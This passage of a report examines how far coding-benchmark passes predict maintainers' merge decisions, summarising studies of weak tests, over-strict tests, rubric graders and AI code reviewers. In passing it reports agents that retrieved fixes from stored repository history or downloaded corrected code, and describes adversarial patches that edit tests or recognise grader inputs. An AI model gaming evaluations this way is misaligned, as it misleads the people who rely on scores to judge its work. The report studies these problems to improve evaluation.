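| The same, with a baseline of 55% or 81% | 16 or 30 | Derived from METR's figures |
| The same, if maintainers accept 10% of bad patches | 28 | Derived from METR's figures |
| The same, if 7 golden patches deserved refusal | 29 | Derived from METR's figures |
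| The same, if 3.7% of test-failing patches are mergeable | 22 | Derived from METR's figures |
| At least 80% progress, unadjusted | 23.8 | METR |
| At least 80% progress, divided by 85% | 18 | Derived from METR's figures |

The gap is large under all of these choices, but its size varies by a factor of about two. The share of passing patches that maintainers would refuse is about 61% with no adjustment, 42% with METR's adjustment, and 50% if maintainers accept one bad patch in ten. "Roughly half" is therefore a fair summary, though not a precise measurement.

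## What closer checks of the tests have found

METR's maintainers concluded that some passing patches did not work, but they had only read the code. Other researchers have run patches that passed SWE-bench's tests to check whether they behave correctly, leaving aside style and scope. Their estimates of the share that behave incorrectly range from about 8% to over 30%, largely because they disagree about what counts as incorrect.

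### Reading the patches

An early study, *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), examined 251 patches that had passed the original SWE-bench tests. The agent SWE-agent had written them with GPT-4. Three of the researchers independently read each patch and compared it with the golden patch, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

The researchers attributed 78 of the 251 passes, or 31%, to weak tests. Of those 78 patches, 32 were incorrect, 37 were incomplete, and 9 changed different files or functions from the human fix. In another 82 cases, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. The remaining 91 patches were good fixes, and 15 of them covered more cases than the human fix did.

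This would cut the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%, but the review does not account for the whole drop. The higher score includes 35 patches that the review left out because their logs did not confirm that every test had passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the same agent had 112 passing patches, and the researchers judged 25 of them (22%) incorrect or incomplete. Such verdicts depend heavily on who reads the patch. A patch that changes a different file from the golden patch may still be a proper fix, and nobody ran these patches on new inputs to check.

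### Running the rest of the project's tests

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original contributor edited. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, also ran the rest. They checked 877 passing patches by three agents on SWE-bench Verified for tests that the golden patch passed and the agent's patch failed. To rule out erratic tests, they repeated each such test 20 times with the golden patch. They also ignored tests of coding conventions, such as one that checks for trailing spaces.

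Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed the projects' full test suites. These are the clearest false acceptances in any of the studies, because the projects' own developers wrote the tests. They are also the easiest to prevent, since a benchmark could run the full suite.

### Comparing behaviour with the golden patch

A project's full test suite has gaps as well, so Wang and colleagues built a tool, PatchDiff, that searches for inputs on which two patches behave differently. It works in four steps:

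1. It runs the project's tests and records which functions they call on the way to the code that either patch changed.
2. It picks up to ten functions that the tests call directly, preferring those closest to the changed code.
3. It gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. It runs each new test 20 times with each patch, and keeps the test only if it always passes with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

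PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The projects' full test suites missed more than 80% of these.

A patch can behave differently from the golden patch and still be correct. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were right. They could not decide about the other 51 because neither the issue nor the repository made the intended behaviour clear.

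One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. A user had reported that creating a point in a certain mode raised an error about imaginary coordinates, even though the coordinates were real numbers. The agent switched off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This removed the false error, but the library then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. Some of the invalid LLVM patches removed a symptom in a similar way.

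One of the undecided cases was a patch for the plotting library Matplotlib. Saving a figure to a file caused a crash because the figure held a reference to its canvas, which Python could not save. The agent's patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is reloaded, while the golden patch keeps it accessible. The only change requested in the issue is to stop the crash.

Wang and colleagues estimate from the certain cases that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the three agents' scores by 6.4 points on average (their abstract gives 6.2). The share would be about 31% if all the undecided patches were wrong too, but only the maintainers could decide that.

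The agents also added behaviour much more often than they left it out. Of the inspected patches, 27% differed from the golden patch because the agent added something, and 5% because it omitted something. Many of the additions handled special cases or made extra safety checks, like the argument checks in the agent's grapheme function that METR published.

### Writing tests to catch wrong patches

Tests that expose one faulty patch can go into the benchmark and catch similar mistakes later. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model decide where a project's test files needed more cases and write those cases. They ran the new tests on the golden patch and on agents' passing patches, and two of the researchers reviewed any difference in the results by hand.

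One example is a function in the charting library seaborn that fits curves and must handle missing values. The original test removes values from both columns of data. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths. The patch passed the test but failed when only one column had missing values.

UTBoost found weak tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. This rate covers only tasks with weak tests, so it doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. UTBoost also found that the program that reads the test logs had misread some test names that ran over two lines. Correcting the program exposed 79 patches that had wrongly passed. In total, 169 passes were false, and 11 of the 45 agents changed places on the leaderboard.

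UTBoost needs a patch to compare with the golden one, so it can find a weak test only if some agent has already passed that test. Two studies from 2026 avoid this limit by deliberately making wrong patches. They alter the golden patch slightly, for instance by reversing a condition, and run the original tests. If an altered patch still passes, they write a new test that the golden patch passes and the altered one fails.

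Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, found at least one such altered version for 385 of the 500 tasks, or 77%. This is the share of tasks whose tests a wrong patch could pass, not how often agents write one. In a sample of 77 tasks, the most common weakness was that the tests tried too few kinds of input, which was true of 56%. Other tests did not run part of the fix or checked its output only superficially.

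A tool called PROBE added 1,014 tests to 211 tasks. With the added tests, ten leading agents scored 4.2 to 9.0 points lower, and 329 of the roughly 3,850 patches that had passed the original tests (8.5%) failed. In one Django task, an agent changed how `escape()` formats special characters but did not update `urlize()`, which has to convert that text back before it processes web addresses. The original test checked only `escape()`.

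Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, report a larger effect. They ran new tests on 11,041 passing patches by 30 agents, and 2,184 (19.8%) failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Scores fell by a similar amount on 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, so harder tasks do not necessarily come with better tests.

The two sets of tests give different results on the same code. For the five agents in the main results of both studies, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by 14.4 points on average, and the PROBE tests by 7.0. Either PROBE misses many real bugs or SWE-ABS fails some good patches, and there is evidence for both.

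- PROBE and UTBoost caught largely different patches when Li and colleagues ran both on the same ten agents. UTBoost caught 129, PROBE caught 329, and only 14 were the same. Each tool therefore misses many patches that the other finds.
- The SWE-ABS researchers checked their own tests by hand and found that those for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details specific to the golden patch. They corrected these tests. If they leave those tasks out altogether, the share of failing patches falls from 19.8% to 15.2%.

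They also classified the faults in 100 of the patches that failed the new tests. Nearly half had faulty logic and about a third were incomplete. But they had no category for patches that were correct despite failing the tests.

Some of the failures are debatable. One Django task was to change how the framework passes a database password to another program. The golden patch converts the password to text first. The 25 agent patches that SWE-ABS caught on this task do not, so they crash if someone has entered the password as a number. That is a real fault, but some maintainers would probably consider it minor.

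### A newer model and a stricter standard

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, tested a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, which passed 85.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They then had a language model search for tests that each passing patch failed and the golden patch passed. It found such tests for 134 of the 425 passing patches, or 31.5%, which lowered the pass rate to 58.2% of all tasks. The paper describes the drop of 26.8 points as a share of the passing patches, but it is a share of all 500 tasks.

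This is close to the 29.6% that Wang and colleagues found with much weaker agents. Both figures measure how many passing patches differ from the golden patch, not how many are wrong. If the differing patches were certainly wrong as often as in Wang and colleagues' sample, about 9% of the newer passing patches would be wrong. Nobody has inspected enough of them to know whether that is the case.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests why a capable model still departs from the golden patch. Using the golden patch as a guide, they wrote a formal specification for each task, a mathematical statement of what the code must do. With this specification, the model passed about 95% of the tasks. Some of the improvement came from being told which functions to change, but most came from the rest of the specification. When the model had to write its own specification from the issue, its score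 did not improve. The model could usually write the code when given the project's exact requirements, which the issue often did not make clear.

| Study | Passing patches checked | What counted against a patch | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | 251, from one agent | Researchers judged that weak tests had let it pass | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 877, from three agents | It failed one of the project's other tests | 7.8% |
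| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | It behaved differently from the golden patch | 29.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same 877 | It was certainly wrong (estimate from a sample) | 11% |
| Yu, Cao and colleagues | 11,041, from 30 agents | It failed a generated test | 19.8% |
| Li and colleagues | About 3,850, from ten agents | It failed a generated test | 8.5% |
| Ma and colleagues | 425, from one model | It behaved differently from the golden patch | 31.5% |

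The first row covers the original SWE-bench, and the other rows cover SWE-bench Verified. All of these studies rely to some extent on the golden patch, so they can penalize an agent for handling a case better than the human who wrote that patch.

### Security flaws

A patch can fix the reported bug and still leave the software open to attack, and ordinary tests rarely try hostile inputs. There is much less evidence about how often this happens. *Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025), a study of attempts to make agents write vulnerable code, has a separate measure for patches that fix the bug but contain a vulnerability. That measure would not show how often such patches occur in ordinary work, where nobody is trying to mislead the agent.

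Even security benchmarks have weak tests. SEC-bench contains 300 known vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs, each with an input that triggers it. According to *PatchBench* (2026), OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the tasks for at most $5 each. But a patch can pass by suppressing the one crash that the input causes, which may leave the flaw open to a different input. A patch can also pass while breaking something that legitimate users need. The vulnerabilities are also public, so the model may have remembered the developers' fixes. The 97.3% pass rate is therefore weak evidence that the programs are now secure, though it does not show how many patches are bad.

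### Good patches that fail

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI screened SWE-bench Verified for this fault in 2024 and published a second check in February 2026. In the second check, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails before its code runs.

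In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the issue did not describe. For example, a SymPy contributor fixed three bugs in one pull request, but the benchmark gives the agent the description of only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

These 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had earlier put the share of flawed tasks at 5% to 10%.

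OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that advice after auditing the benchmark's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately, and their review put the number at 249 (34.1%).

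The faults included tests that were too strict, descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements, and tests so loose that incomplete fixes could pass. Loose tests were the engineers' most common choice of main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. The true share may be higher because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which provide little evidence of loose tests.

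The company Datacurve found similar problems in a small random sample of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. It ran ten model configurations on each task three times and had a language model judge the patches. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the benchmark's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it makes a competing benchmark, DeepSWE, for which it found rates of 1.1% and 0.3%. Still, its approach is sensible. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's graders as hand-written programs that check observable behaviour and do not require a specific implementation.

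Correcting an overly strict test can make a failing patch pass. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, includes a task in which a program had to accept descriptions in a second text format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three patches that added support for the second format and left the old one unchanged. All three failed because the tests also required the program to convert old descriptions to the new format, as the reference patch did. After the benchmark's developers removed that requirement, the same three patches passed.

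### Why METR found so few

METR found one false rejection in 27 issues, while OpenAI found faulty tests in 59.4% of the tasks it checked. But OpenAI had picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, and faulty tests are common among those. METR's agents failed about 43% of all issues, often because their patches were wrong.

OpenAI's engineers checked whether the tests could reject a valid solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether a particular patch was good enough to merge. These are separate problems, so a task can have an unfair test and still receive a bad patch.

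By a rough calculation, if METR's agents failed all 82 of the faulty tasks, those tasks would make up about 38% of their failures, or ten of METR's 27 issues. If the patches for those ten issues were as good as the ones that passed, the maintainers would have accepted 39% of them, or about four, but METR found one. The difference could be due to chance in such a small sample, and some of the ten patches were probably wrong for other reasons. The calculation also assumes that faulty tests are as common in METR's three projects as in the rest of the benchmark.

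Over-strict tests matter more as models improve, because faulty tasks make up a growing share of the tasks models still fail. These tests distort an 80% score more than a 20% score.

### Passes that say little about the agent

Some agents pass the tests because they have seen the answer. About a third of the passing patches that Aleithan and colleagues examined were for issues that already contained the solution. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, by the Center for AI Safety, describes agents that found the fix in the repository's stored history or downloaded the corrected code. The center hid the history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that stronger models might find other ways to get the fix.

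Models can also memorize a fix during training. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced details of golden patches when prompted. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not spell out, and GPT-5.2 correctly recalled which version of Django had introduced it.

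A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks could score at most 83.6%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 85.0% in Ma and colleagues' experiment. It must have passed at least seven of them, whether from memory, by luck or by correctly guessing what the project would want.

A pass that comes from a leak or memorization is poor evidence of skill, but the patch may be excellent. A maintainer would have no reason to refuse an exact copy of the golden patch. Leaks and memorization therefore inflate test scores without necessarily widening the gap between those scores and merge rates, and may even narrow it.

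### How much of the maintainer gap better tests could close

Estimates of the share of passing patches that are wrong range from about 8% to 20%, excluding the studies that count every difference as an error and the early study based on reading. METR's maintainers would refuse 42% of passing patches after the adjustment for strictness. Tests that caught all the wrong patches would therefore remove roughly a fifth to a half of the refusals. The comparison is rough because the studies used different agents and have only three projects in common. METR's maintainers refused many patches for functional faults, which fits the upper part of that range better than the lower.

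The upper limit could be even higher, because many of the patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify may be wrong. But no one can write a fair test for those patches until a maintainer decides what the code should do. If the benchmark's developers just adopt the golden patch's behaviour, they risk repeating the problem with `get_annotation`, where a test fails good patches for not guessing a detail. Stating the maintainer's decision in the issue as well as in the test would avoid this.

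The rest of the gap concerns code that behaves correctly. The stdlib-js patch that duplicated an existing grapheme counter would pass any test of what its function returns. Some human fixes do not change behaviour. When Ma and colleagues tried to write specifications for 266 Python tasks in SWE-bench Pro, they failed on 22 because the golden patch changed nothing that a specification could express. Most of those patches only renamed or moved code.

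Automatic checks could still catch a few quality problems, such as stray spaces. Wang and colleagues set aside the tests for these, but a benchmark meant to predict merging could restore them. For most other quality problems, someone has to read the patch, or write down what a maintainer would look for and have a model apply those criteria.

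## Graders built to apply maintainers' standards

A maintainer can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good patch for a particular task must meet, and a program can then apply it to any number of patches. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, used this idea in FrontierCode, a benchmark it released in June 2026.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria, so each decided what "mergeable" means in their own project. The agent receives a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's general guidelines on tests, formatting and style. It has to work out everything else from the code, as a new human contributor would.

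### How FrontierCode checks a patch

FrontierCode combines six kinds of check. The invented `parse_price` patches from the start show what each one adds:

| Check | How it works | Effect on a `parse_price` patch |
|---|---|---|
| Injected tests | The grader adds the maintainer's tests to the repository and runs them | Catches "12,50" becoming 1250, if the maintainer thought to test it |
| Commands | The grader runs tools such as the project's build and formatting checks, which must finish without an error | Catches badly formatted code |
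| The agent's tests on the unfixed code | The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they must fail | Catches a new test that tries only "15.50", which already worked |
| Adapted tests | A language model adjusts the maintainer's tests to fit the agent's version | Saves a good patch that words an error message differently |
| Scope limits | The grader checks which files changed, how many lines changed and sometimes where | Catches the forty reformatted lines |
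| Judged criteria | A language model compares the patch with a written criterion and gives it a score, which must reach a threshold | Catches the comma rule copied from `strip_separators` |

The check on the agent's own tests takes little compute and doesn't depend on a model's opinion, but a poor test can satisfy it. If a patch adds a new function, any test that calls the function will fail on the old code because the function isn't there. The check also doesn't verify that a test expects the right answer. Suppose the agent that deletes every comma also writes a test that wrongly expects "12,50" to give 1250. The old code stops with an error on that input, so the test fails there, as the check requires.

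Adapted tests are meant to prevent unfair failures like the one over `get_annotation` in the pylint task. Cognition's tool, mutagent, uses a language model to edit the tests, or sometimes the application code, to match the agent's choices. The tests then run as usual. This should let good patches pass when they use a different name, but the model has to distinguish superficial differences from real ones. If it changes an expected result along with a name, a wrong patch can pass. Cognition gives no separate error rate for this step.

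### Blockers, scores and pass rates

Maintainers mark each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails even one blocker is unacceptable. Many blockers concern correctness, but some concern performance or scope. Non-blockers concern qualities such as readability, and failing one would not necessarily stop a merge.

A patch passes if it meets every blocker. Its score is then the total weight of the criteria it meets, as a share of the maximum. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

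Suppose an agent attempts a task five times. Three of its patches fail a blocker, and the other two earn 90% and 70% of the available weight. The pass rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The score is (0 + 0 + 0 + 90 + 70) / 5, or 32%. The score can never be higher than the pass rate, because a passing patch earns at most 100%.

The pass rate is therefore more comparable to a merge rate, but Cognition's headline figures are scores. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest tasks in the first release, at 13.4%. If its passing patches earned 80% of the weight on average, about 17% of its patches passed.

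### A patch that works and scores zero

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The maintainer wants the agent to write a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in the code. The function has to add the prefix "warning:", write to standard error (the channel for diagnostic messages), and ignore the setting that controls how much the program prints.

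Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may rely on them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote something like this:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may rely on them.\n";
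```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error, so both versions print the same text, and no test of the program's output could distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a log file, the agent's version will send only the first line of each warning to the file and print the rest on the screen. The requirement to use the function for the whole message is a blocker, and the patch fails it, so the patch scores zero.

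The maintainer has a good case, because the task, as described, was to use the function in every warning message, and a three-line message is still one message. Having a single function is also meant to prevent this kind of future mistake. The severity of the verdict is more debatable, since in an ordinary review the maintainer could leave one comment and merge the corrected patch an hour later. METR's maintainers could have recorded such a patch as, say, 90% of the way to mergeable, but FrontierCode gives it the same score as a patch that does not compile.

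### Scores by version

The first release has three nested sets of tasks: Extended (all 150), Main (the hardest 100) and Diamond (the hardest 50). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 37% on Extended and 3.8% on Diamond.

Because the sets are nested, the scores on the easier tasks can be calculated by subtraction. Opus 4.8 must have averaged about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, assuming that the same reasoning setting was best for all three sets. Kimi K2.6 averaged about 79% on the easiest 50. The 13.4% describes only the tasks on which models do worst. On the easiest third of the benchmark, Opus 4.8 met every blocker in at least 87% of its attempts.

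Cognition then revised the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a page that describes the revision and charts its results, lists only the Main and Extended sets. In version 1.1, a run also scores zero if the agent looked up a solution on the internet. A larger change came on 27 October 2026 with Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which reports eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
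|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The 13.4% and 54.6% figures come from different versions, and the lower one covers only the hardest tasks, so they don't show that the best model became four times as good between June and October.

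Every model scores lower on version 2.0, largely by design. The reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, and the tasks have 43% more blockers. More blockers lower scores even if each one is no harder than before. If a model meets all the blockers in 60% of its attempts, and the blockers are equally hard and independent, 43% more of them would reduce that to 0.6^1.43, or about 48%.

The gap between the best and worst of the eight models grew from about 11 points to 28, so version 2.0 separates the models more clearly. Part of the reason may be the criteria that Cognition calls "thoroughness", which are requirements that the description leaves out but that an agent should be able to infer from the code. For example, if the description reports a bug in one place and parallel code has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

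A good maintainer expects a patch to be thorough, even in ways the issue does not spell out. But OpenAI counted it as a fault in SWE-bench Verified when tests checked for things the issue did not describe. A thoroughness criterion is fair only if a competent contributor could have inferred it, and someone has to judge that for each task.

### Who has checked the verdicts

Outsiders can't make that judgment because Cognition keeps the tasks private. This keeps the solutions out of models' training data, but readers have to trust a company that sells a coding agent and ranks the models such agents run on. Epoch AI's chart takes its results from Cognition's leaderboard, so it is not an independent check.

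Cognition checks the rubrics carefully. Each task's author plays a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a bad patch past the rubric, and Devin looks for further loopholes. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, to see whether the rubric wrongly fails it. Four more solutions of different quality test whether the rubric gives them different scores. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the task. Researchers also solve a random subset of the tasks themselves to test whether the instructions are clear.

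The main evidence that this works is an 81% figure that Lu and colleagues describe in two ways. At the top of the announcement, they say FrontierCode has an "81% lower false positive rate" than SWE-bench Pro. Further down, they say it produces 81% fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks". The first description covers only bad patches that pass, and the comparison is with one benchmark. The second also covers good patches that fail, and the comparison is with several benchmarks.

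The difference matters because any grader can accept fewer bad patches by being stricter, but it will then reject more good ones. A relative reduction is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. An 81% reduction would lower Datacurve's 8.5% estimate for SWE-bench Pro to about 1.6%, but Cognition may have started from a different rate.

Either way, the figure concerns correctness, because Lu and colleagues define the two errors as rewarding wrong solutions and penalizing correct ones. By that definition, the verdict on the `LOG_WARNING` patch could be an error, since the program behaves exactly as the maintainer asked. An 81% reduction in such errors would not show that FrontierCode's verdicts match maintainers' decisions to merge.

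To show that maintainers would merge the patches that pass FrontierCode's rubric, researchers would need to give maintainers a mix of passing and failing patches, without the verdicts, and ask which they would merge. METR did this for SWE-bench's tests, but neither of Cognition's announcements mentions such a review for FrontierCode, and none appears to have been published elsewhere. Cognition's statement that any patch meeting the criteria "would actually be approved" remains an assumption. It is reasonable because maintainers wrote the criteria, but people often apply a standard differently from how they describe it.

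A second maintainer from the same project would be particularly useful, because one person's standards can be a poor guide to the project's. METR's maintainers refused about a third of the human-written patches their projects had merged. A FrontierCode blocker may be a project requirement or one maintainer's preference. Such a preference can reduce a score to zero, even if it would have been only a passing comment in a real review.

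FrontierCode's standard may also be higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first release. Sometimes this is because the task combines several pull requests or has no exact counterpart in the project's history. But Cognition also found overlooked edge cases in the merged changes, including a security vulnerability that it reported to the project. Nobody has published how often the original human changes would pass the rubrics, a figure that would be FrontierCode's equivalent of METR's golden baseline.

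### ExpertCrowd-SWE and its deliberately bad patches

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, November 2026) makes more of its quality control visible. The benchmark has 100 tasks written by engineers from the network of Toptal, a company that supplies freelance specialists. The tasks cover 87 open-source projects in 11 languages. The median request is 148 words long, and the median reference solution changes 471 lines. No task could use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, so an agent cannot simply reproduce a memorized fix.

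The graders also have weighted criteria, but failing a blocker is less costly than in FrontierCode. It caps the score at a level set for the task, for instance 60%. Some tasks also have gates, which are conditions such as leaving the project's existing tests untouched. A patch that fails a gate scores zero. In symbols, if the criteria have weights *w* that add up to 1 and the patch earns *c* on each, the score is

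- 0 if any gate fails
- the smaller of Σ*wc* and the cap if a blocker fails
- Σ*wc* otherwise.

A patch that earns 85% of the weight but fails a blocker with a 60% cap scores 60% in ExpertCrowd-SWE and would score zero in FrontierCode. ExpertCrowd-SWE's rule better reflects how much work is left, while FrontierCode's is closer to a maintainer's decision on the patch as submitted.

Before a task can enter the benchmark, its grader must give the reference solution full marks. It must also give zero to the untouched code and to a patch that only adds a comment. Nearly half of the tasks have further control patches with known answers:

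- Alternative patches solve the task in a different way and must pass (35 tasks).
- Adversarial patches cheat, for example by editing the tests, recognizing the grader's inputs or switching off the feature, and must fail (30 tasks).
- Lazy patches do little or nothing and must score low (42 tasks).

These controls directly test whether a grader is too strict, failing an alternative patch, or too loose, passing a cheating one. But 65 tasks have no alternative patch, so nobody has shown that their graders accept any solution except the reference. Like ordinary tests, the controls also cover only mistakes that their writers thought of. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge audit the graders on real agents' patches and to publish how often the judge and the graders disagree.

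Seven models each attempted every task five times in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Opus 5.5 earned full marks in only 26.6% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. The developers selected the tasks to be difficult for current models.

Blockers and gates made little difference to these scores. About 8% of all runs hit a blocker's cap, and about 2% failed a gate. Without those rules, Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points higher, so they account for about a ninth of the points it lost. It lost the rest on the weighted criteria, almost all of which test what the program does. Criteria judged by a language model appear in only 10 of the 100 tasks and carry less than 1% of the total weight.

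The developers kept that share low because they doubted that such judgments were reliable. As a result, the graders mostly measure whether the code works, even though the task writers had instructions to ask "would you merge it?" Duplicating an existing helper, for example, would usually not lower an agent's score. ExpertCrowd-SWE is therefore better evidence about incomplete or faulty work than about quality. The task writers had to be engineers who knew the code well, but they did not have to be maintainers of the projects.

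One result shows why a maintainer's opinion would still be useful. On a task for Asynq, a library that runs jobs in the background, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero in every run, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%. Vrdoljak and colleagues call this the clearest case of gates catching behaviour that tests alone would reward. They may be right, but they also advise task writers to investigate when a model scores zero five times in a row, because a broken grader would produce the same result. Toptal has published 24 of the tasks and kept the other 76 private.

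### Comparing a patch with the accepted change

Writing a rubric takes days of an expert's time. *Learning to Commit* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a method that takes less expert time, measuring how closely an agent's patch resembled the change that experts accepted. It counted the files that both had edited and measured how much longer the agent's patch was. Two language models also compared patches for scope, logic, redundancy and style.

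The experiment tested whether agents do better after studying a project's earlier changes. It used only seven test tasks, all from one internal repository, and the results were noisy. When an agent that had not studied the earlier changes did the same seven tasks four times, the overlap between its files and the experts' ranged from 61% to 72%. The largest improvement from studying was 19 points, and part of it may have been luck.

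Similarity is also a doubtful substitute for a maintainer's judgment. It can show that a patch is bloated, as in all four rounds, where the patches by the agent that had not studied averaged at least almost twice the length of the experts'. But a good solution that takes a different approach also scores badly.

### An AI model as the reviewer

Having an AI model review each patch without a rubric would be simpler still. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% of whom said their organizations already rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

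In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested how well this works on 90 patches that agents had written for Django tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All 90 passed the benchmark's tests, but only 35 were correct. The other 55 were wrong, most of which failed the stricter SWE-ABS tests that Yu and colleagues had built.

Three Claude models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers saw the issue and the repository with the patch applied. They could run code and write their own tests, but could not access the internet or see the official fix. They were told to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered, and to treat remarks on style as comments, so the experiment covers only the correctness part of a maintainer's job.

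| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct patches rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 |

Even the best combination of model and effort level, Opus 5.5 at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches. More effort helped all three models. Opus 5.5 improved almost entirely between low and medium effort, while the two smaller models improved substantially between medium and high. At low effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 18 patches without any reasoning before its answer, and 6 of those patches were wrong.

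The sample contains far more wrong patches than a reviewer would normally see. On the SWE-ABS labels, only about 17% of passing Django patches are wrong. Shen and colleagues calculate that filtering these patches with Opus 5.5 at high effort would reduce the share of wrong patches among those accepted to about 9%. Each review costs about 12 cents.

Repeating the same review may not help much. When Opus 5.5 reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave each one the same verdict as before. A different model catches somewhat different mistakes. Of the 55 wrong patches, Opus 5.5 at medium effort rejected 29 and Haiku 5.5 at high effort rejected 27, with 22 rejected by both. Rejecting every patch that either model rejected would have stopped 34 of the 55, but it would also have blocked more good patches.

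GitHub has adopted a version of this idea. Copilot's most thorough setting gives one change to eight AI reviewers and combines their findings, according to *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026). A Korean news report, *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), says that mixing different models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% for a budget of $3.

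### Defects that the reviewers named but let through

In the Django experiment, reviewers often accepted a wrong patch even though their own comments described the defect. Across all the models and effort levels, they accepted a wrong patch 290 times. Their comments described the defect that made the patch wrong in 111 of those reviews and part of it in another 64. In 106, they raised no concerns.

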